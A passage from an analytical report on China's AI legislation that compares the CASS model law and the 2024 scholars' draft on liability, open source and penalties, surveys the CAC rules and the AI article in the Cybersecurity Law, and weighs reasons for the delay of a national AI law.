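Neither draft would make companies pay for all harm regardless of fault. Under Article 66 of the model law, a developer or provider must pay if its AI infringed someone's personal rights and the company failed to meet its duties, unless it proves that it was not at fault. Under Article 85 of the 2024 draft, a provider of critical AI must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault, even if nobody has shown that it breached a duty. Other providers must pay if they failed to meet their duties.

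Putting the burden of proof on the company helps victims, who cannot see inside a model, but the company may then have to pay for an error that its own engineers cannot explain. The 2024 draft would use insurance to spread the cost (Article 91) and leave defective products to ordinary product liability (Article 88).

Article 87 of the 2024 draft also limits a provider's liability for what its users do. Under this rule, modelled on the "safe harbour" that protects websites, a provider that acts promptly on a complaint does not share liability for a user's wrongdoing unless it knew or should have known of it. Pan Jingui, a law professor quoted in 检察日报, argued that the safe harbour does not fit generative AI easily, because an AI developer chooses the training data, designs the model and filters its output, whereas a website hosts what others write.

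The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, without waiting for a statute. The opinion bases liability on fault and lets open-source developers avoid liability, as Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Shen's reason for the open-source provision was that people who give a model away free cannot control what others later do with it.

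### Open source and research

Chen criticised version 1.0 for treating open-source models like any others, arguing that researchers who release them may not be able to afford continuing compliance and that the models put competitive pressure on dominant firms that keep their best work closed. The other team's 2024 draft meets this objection by excluding AI research and "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether (Article 95).

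With an exemption this wide, a free, open foundation model would not be subject to the draft's critical AI duties, however large it was. This is a problem because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, so checks before release matter more for open models than for closed ones. Article 90 is also hard to reconcile with the exemption. It exempts open-source foundation models from one form of shared liability, which would be unnecessary for a free model that the law did not cover at all.

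Hangzhou's draft regulation would protect open-source data from some liability but also introduce graded security assessments for open-source projects. The model law's nearest equivalent for research is a supervised trial, or "sandbox", with reduced duties and liability (Article 56).

### Penalties

The maximum fines in the two drafts are almost the same. For serious violations, both allow up to 50 million yuan or a share of the previous year's revenue, 4 per cent in the model law (Article 61) and 5 per cent in the 2024 draft (Article 82). Managers could be fined up to 1 million yuan, and under the 2024 draft they could also be barred from senior posts. A fine based on revenue affects large companies that would hardly notice a fixed one, but it means little to a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing.

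Both teams propose lighter penalties for companies with effective compliance systems (Articles 69 and 93). This rewards prevention, though it favours firms that can afford a legal department. Version 1.0 has gaps that a ministry's lawyers would have to close. For example, its general fines cover breaches of Articles 34 to 51 but not Article 33, which requires testing a system before release.

### An example: an open-weight model in a hospital

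Suppose a Chinese company trains a large model and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, for anyone to download free. A hospital adapts the model to read scans, and a patient suffers harm after a missed tumour.

| Question | CASS model law 1.0 | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | The company, if the model is on the negative list. The hospital too, if its system is listed and it counts as a provider | Not the company, if its model counts as open source. The hospital needs the medical licences that other laws require (Article 72) |
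| Who must test? | The company, before release, and the hospital if it counts as a developer or provider (Article 33) | The developer and provider of the diagnostic system, before launch (Article 42) and then every year (Article 54) |
| Who pays? | A developer or provider that breached its duties and cannot prove it was not at fault (Article 66) | The provider of the diagnostic system, unless it proves it was not at fault (Article 85), or the hospital as a user at fault (Article 86) |

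Under the model law, the company is a provider even though it charges nothing, because its model is open to the public. If the model is on the list, the company needs a permit before it starts training, when it can hardly know that a hospital will use the model. The hospital's position is less clear. If its doctors only consult the system, the hospital looks like a user, and Article 66 does not apply to users. If it sells AI diagnosis to patients, it is probably a provider. If it adapts the model, it may also be a developer.

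The 2024 draft puts more of the burden on the hospital. Because diagnosis affects life, the adapted system is probably critical AI. A hospital that built it would have to assess it without a legal right to the original company's help. Article 72 lets doctors use the output only as a reference, which gives the patient a claim if a doctor relied on it alone. But the company that trained the model, and knows most about its weaknesses, would owe the patient nothing under the draft.

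That result depends on whether publishing a model's weights is enough to make it "open source", a term the draft does not define. If a court decided that open source also required publishing the code or training data, the company would lose the exemption, and a large enough model would become critical AI, with the duties that follow.

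## Why the law has waited and which rules apply meanwhile

AI companies in China already have to follow a set of departmental rules, each covering one use or aspect of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued most of them, alone or with other ministries. Some people give these rules as their main reason for not hurrying a general law.

### The rules already in force

The table follows the survey by the law firm Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). It leaves out filing and security assessment, which several of the rules share.

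| Subject | In force since | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank, search or generate content, or to dispatch work | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; set no unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Providers of synthetic text, voices, images and virtual figures, and their technical suppliers | Label face swaps and cloned voices; get separate consent before editing a person's face or voice |
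| Generative AI | August 2023 | Services open to the public in China | Record where training data came from and check that it is lawful; remove illegal content and retrain the model against it |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Providers, and platforms that distribute AI content | Add a label people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Ethics review (trial rules) | March 2026 | Universities, research and health institutions, companies | Review projects in an ethics committee; send three high-risk kinds of work to outside experts |
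| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Services built on continuing emotional interaction | Check users' ages; offer minors no virtual intimate relationships; step in when a user threatens self-harm |

In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, the first-listed drafter of the 2024 scholars' draft, traces the CAC's rules to particular public worries. The first worries were opaque ranking and information bubbles, followed by convincing fakes, then general-purpose chatbots, and most recently emotional dependence on AI companions.

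The strongest control is filing, which applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover most popular chatbots and content platforms. Providers must assess the security of these services themselves and file the algorithms, and providers of generative AI must also file or register the service itself. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) described the filing procedure for consumer chatbots as effectively a vetting process. Companies send algorithm details to the national regulator and model details to local ones, and officials ask about training data, computing resources and intended uses before they approve a product.

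CAC teams also check how reliably models give acceptable answers on politically sensitive subjects, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The figures do not show how many applicants the regulator rejected. Other duties have had less effect. Platforms added a switch to turn off recommendations, but Singer and Sheehan consider a duty to "actively transmit positive energy" too vague to enforce.

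The newest rules cover human-like services such as AI companions, but not customer service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants. The CAC and four other departments released them on 10 April 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. A provider must send a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches such a service, when new technology greatly changes the service, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a user clearly threatens suicide, the provider must offer help and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

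The rules overlap. The operator of a companion app with a synthetic face and voice probably has to file both the algorithm and the generative AI service, label the output, and submit a separate assessment of the emotional interaction. A draft from April 2026 would also require the operator to display the words "digital human" throughout. Regulators have removed one overlap, so a company whose earlier filing included an ethics review does not have to repeat the outside expert check.

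Article 2 of the generative AI measures also leaves a gap by exempting any system that its developer or user does not offer to the public in China. A bank could use a model internally to assess loan applicants without filing it under the measures, though the law on personal information would still apply.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since passing it in 2016. The 14-article amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. It raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added a new Article 20 on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

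Article 20 commits the state to promoting and supervising AI. Promotion covers basic theory, algorithms, training data and computing power, while supervision covers ethical norms, risk monitoring and security. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (Zou Xuegeng, 2026) quotes the paragraph in full. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in introducing its translation that the amendment also encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

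The AI article was a late addition to the bill. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, announced the planned provision after the first reading in September 2025 and before the second. 央视新闻 reported that Wang called it a provision "of principle" (原则性规定). It gives companies no specific duties and sets no penalty for violations.

The article's value comes from its rank as part of a statute, which means that only the legislature can remove it, whereas an agency can repeal its own rules. The CAC had to base its 2023 measures on general laws about cybersecurity, data, personal information and science, but it can now cite a law that names AI as a subject of security supervision. The legal directory Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* likewise treats the article as a basis for later AI rules. Zou adds that the article puts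 into statute the principle that development and security count equally, which was previously scattered across agency rules.

Article 20 is still a weak legal basis for extensive duties. It does not settle whether the CAC may require permits, how large fines may be, or who pays when a system causes harm.

The main drafters of the cybersecurity bill were the Legislative Affairs Commission and the Party's cyberspace office, which is the CAC under its Party name. The Council of Chairpersons submitted it, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, so it did not reach the legislature as a State Council bill. If an AI law took the same route, the State Council's plans and the Ministry of Justice's review would be poor guides to its progress.

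### Local regulations

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, mainly to help the industry grow. A second round followed in 2026. By October, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had drafts at first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading, according to the state magazine Outlook's *AI立法地方探路* (2026).

Jiangsu's legislature took up its draft on 29 July. The drafters had no national law directly above it to follow, so they borrowed from Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the AI industry, as Xinhua Daily reported in *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). Most of the draft is about growth, promising affordable computing power for small firms, better access to public data and support for one-person companies. It would also require providers in fields such as health care, finance and justice to explain an algorithmic decision, on request,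 to a person whose rights it may affect. Hangzhou's draft includes a provision against using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, told 环球时报 (2026) that local laws could come first and the country could then learn from them. But experts and local lawmakers told Outlook that liability, citizens' rights and matters crossing provincial borders need national legislation. Any local provision that conflicts with a later national law also loses its effect under the Legislation Law.

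### Growth and competition with the United States

No known official statement explains why the State Council dropped the AI law's name in 2025 or why it promised "comprehensive legislation" a year later. Analysts have suggested several reasons for the delay, and each can be roughly checked against these two changes in wording.

Singer and Sheehan link the delay to a turn towards growth. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind, when the economy was weak and the United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Scholars objected, companies including Baidu lobbied, and the final measures were milder. Singer and Sheehan write that China put off its comprehensive law amid the same push for development.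 MLex heard similar arguments from industry in 2024, along with an official slogan that "lack of development is the greatest insecurity".

This is good evidence of caution, but the dates fit Singer and Sheehan's account less well. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. Yet the State Council listed the AI law in 2023 and 2024, when China was catching up, and dropped the name in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model had restored China's confidence. Singer and Sheehan can answer that the economy was still weak in 2025, and they do stress that the two pressures no longer pushed in the same direction, but their theory then allows either loosening or tightening.

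The revival in 2026 is easier to explain if officials now want the law to help industry. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the generative AI measures and local AI laws already served to enable the industry and gave the public little protection. The Standing Committee announced a motion for an AI law in June 2025, and the motion sought state funding and favourable financial policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law*. Such a law would appeal to the NDRC, an economic planning ministry that has been the law's main public advocate since July.

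### Rivalry among ministries

MLex found that the agencies governing AI often pursue different agendas. Singer and Sheehan describe how the NDRC rose after 2022 to challenge the CAC's dominance. The NDRC signed the generative AI measures second, ahead of five other ministries, and the order of signatures is one sign of influence in Beijing.

Neither source attributes the delay to rivalry between ministries, but the inference is reasonable because a general AI law would have to settle who leads. If rivalry is the cause, ministries would keep making rules in their own fields while the law had no official drafter, and the law would advance once one of them took charge. Events since 2025 roughly match this. In December, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) reported that internet authorities were considering temporary general rules while the law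 was on hold. Eight months later, the NDRC was promising to speed up the law.

However, the record could look the same if the government had just decided to wait. The ministries have also agreed on narrower texts. Seven bodies signed the generative AI measures, and five issued the rules on human-like services. Only the ministries' private exchanges could show whether a dispute over leadership delayed the law.

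### A technology that keeps changing

Yao Xu of Fudan University argues for patience in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao says that the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible, and that lawmakers should meanwhile move "fast in small steps".

The unsettled state of AI would explain the retreat of 2025, but AI was no more settled in May 2026, when the State Council promised to speed up AI legislation. The argument for waiting works better if officials' knowledge is what has to mature. In Legal Daily in July 2026, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS set three conditions for a comprehensive law: lawmakers must understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the present rules and their enforcement work. Several years of filings, lawsuits and local drafts could plausibly have improved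 their understanding of the last two.

Officials may also have been unsure what kind of text they wanted. In March 2026, Xu Anbiao, who sits on the NPC committee that revises bills between readings, told 环球时报 that the level and form of AI legislation still needed study. This is one of the few official remarks to identify an obstacle, and it is consistent with the 2025 plan's use of the vague word "legislation".

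### Existing rules and the European example

In 2024, according to MLex, industry leaders argued that the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, together with the CAC's rules, were enough. Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission partly agreed and suggested using existing laws or judicial interpretations for problems such as copyright in training data. Wang preferred "small, flexible, and fast" legislation. Article 20 and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion on AI disputes follow this approach.

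This explanation fits 2025 best. The legal directory Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes a pivot from a standalone law to the existing legal framework, and Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) identifies a more sector-specific approach in the October amendment. But a government satisfied with narrow rules would have little reason to promise comprehensive legislation in 2026, and the government was not fully satisfied with them in 2025 either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* notes that the State Council's "AI Plus" policy again called for advancing AI legislation that August, three months after the name disappeared.

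Wang contrasted the small, fast approach with the European Union's AI Act, a single law from 2024 that grades systems by risk. MLex reported that Chinese regulators were reluctant to copy it in full. Critics say the Act's strict grading makes it harder for small firms to innovate, according to *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) by Wang Yi, also of CASS. Other scholars consider the Act a useful reference. Xu and Zhang draw on it to propose a general law with specific rules beneath it, and clear safety limits so that security concerns do not spread to everything.

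The European example may have shaped what Chinese officials want in a law. It is a weaker explanation for the delay, because the State Council listed the AI law again in May 2024, when the EU's AI Act was close to final adoption. No known official statement links the 2025 wording to the European example.

Most likely, officials never gave up on a general law but stopped wanting the one they had first planned. Concern about growth and a preference for narrow rules would explain the vaguer wording of 2025. A law meant more to support industry, with a ministry ready to promote it, would explain the revival. This remains a guess until a draft appears.

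### Sectoral rules first, or one law now?

In the interview, Zhi gave a full defence of making sectoral rules first. Zhi argued that narrow rules have dealt with real problems and can be precise because AI's uses differ so much between industries. In Zhi's view, a law that tried to cover everything might end up as a set of vague principles, while courts and local governments can gain experience now for a unified law once conditions are ripe.

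The Carnegie Endowment (2023) already expected the CAC's rules to lay the groundwork for a national AI law in the years ahead. But the State Council first listed the AI law in June 2023, before the generative AI measures had taken effect. Officials then seem to have thought that they could begin preparing the law without years of experience with sectoral rules.

Many Chinese legal scholars want legislation to move faster. The editors of the 2024 journal forum called this the mainstream academic view. Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads Sichuan's lawyers' association, told 环球时报 that the rules are fragmented and mostly address single problems. In Li's view, China lacks a higher-level law that sets common principles and divides up powers.

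Wang Yi argues that the scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Ministries can close many of the gaps without a general law. The ethics rules of 2026, for example, already apply inside companies, where the generative AI measures often do not. However, ministries usually act only after they see a problem, and Zhang Linghan counts responding to observable rather than hypothetical risks as a feature of China's approach. This worked tolerably for fake videos but would work poorly for a danger that causes a disaster the first time it occurs.

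Supporters of sectoral rules have a harder time answering the objection about duplication, because every new rule can require another assessment. A general law could merge the filings, but only if it included an express provision to do so. The CASS model law would add its own filing system.

Zhi largely agrees with the critics about legal rank, and wants the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment eventually raised above departmental rules. A State Council regulation could do this sooner than a law. Zhi also lists unclear liability as a gap to fill. The Supreme People's Court has told judges how to apply existing law to AI, but creating new grounds of liability is up to the legislature, which could add them to the Civil Code without passing an AI law.

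Several scholars want something in between. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence ‘Law(s)’ in China*, favour legislating in phases. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan proposed a law of general provisions that lawmakers would complete step by step. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a framework that sets out the values the whole industry must attend to, and who decides which questions by what procedure.

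Zhi's warning about vague principles applies most directly to a short law like this. But which ministry leads is a concrete question, and no ministry can settle it by issuing its own rule. The case for waiting also has a weakness, because Zhi's three conditions include no test for when lawmakers have met them. Anyone who prefers delay can therefore always argue that it is too early to legislate.
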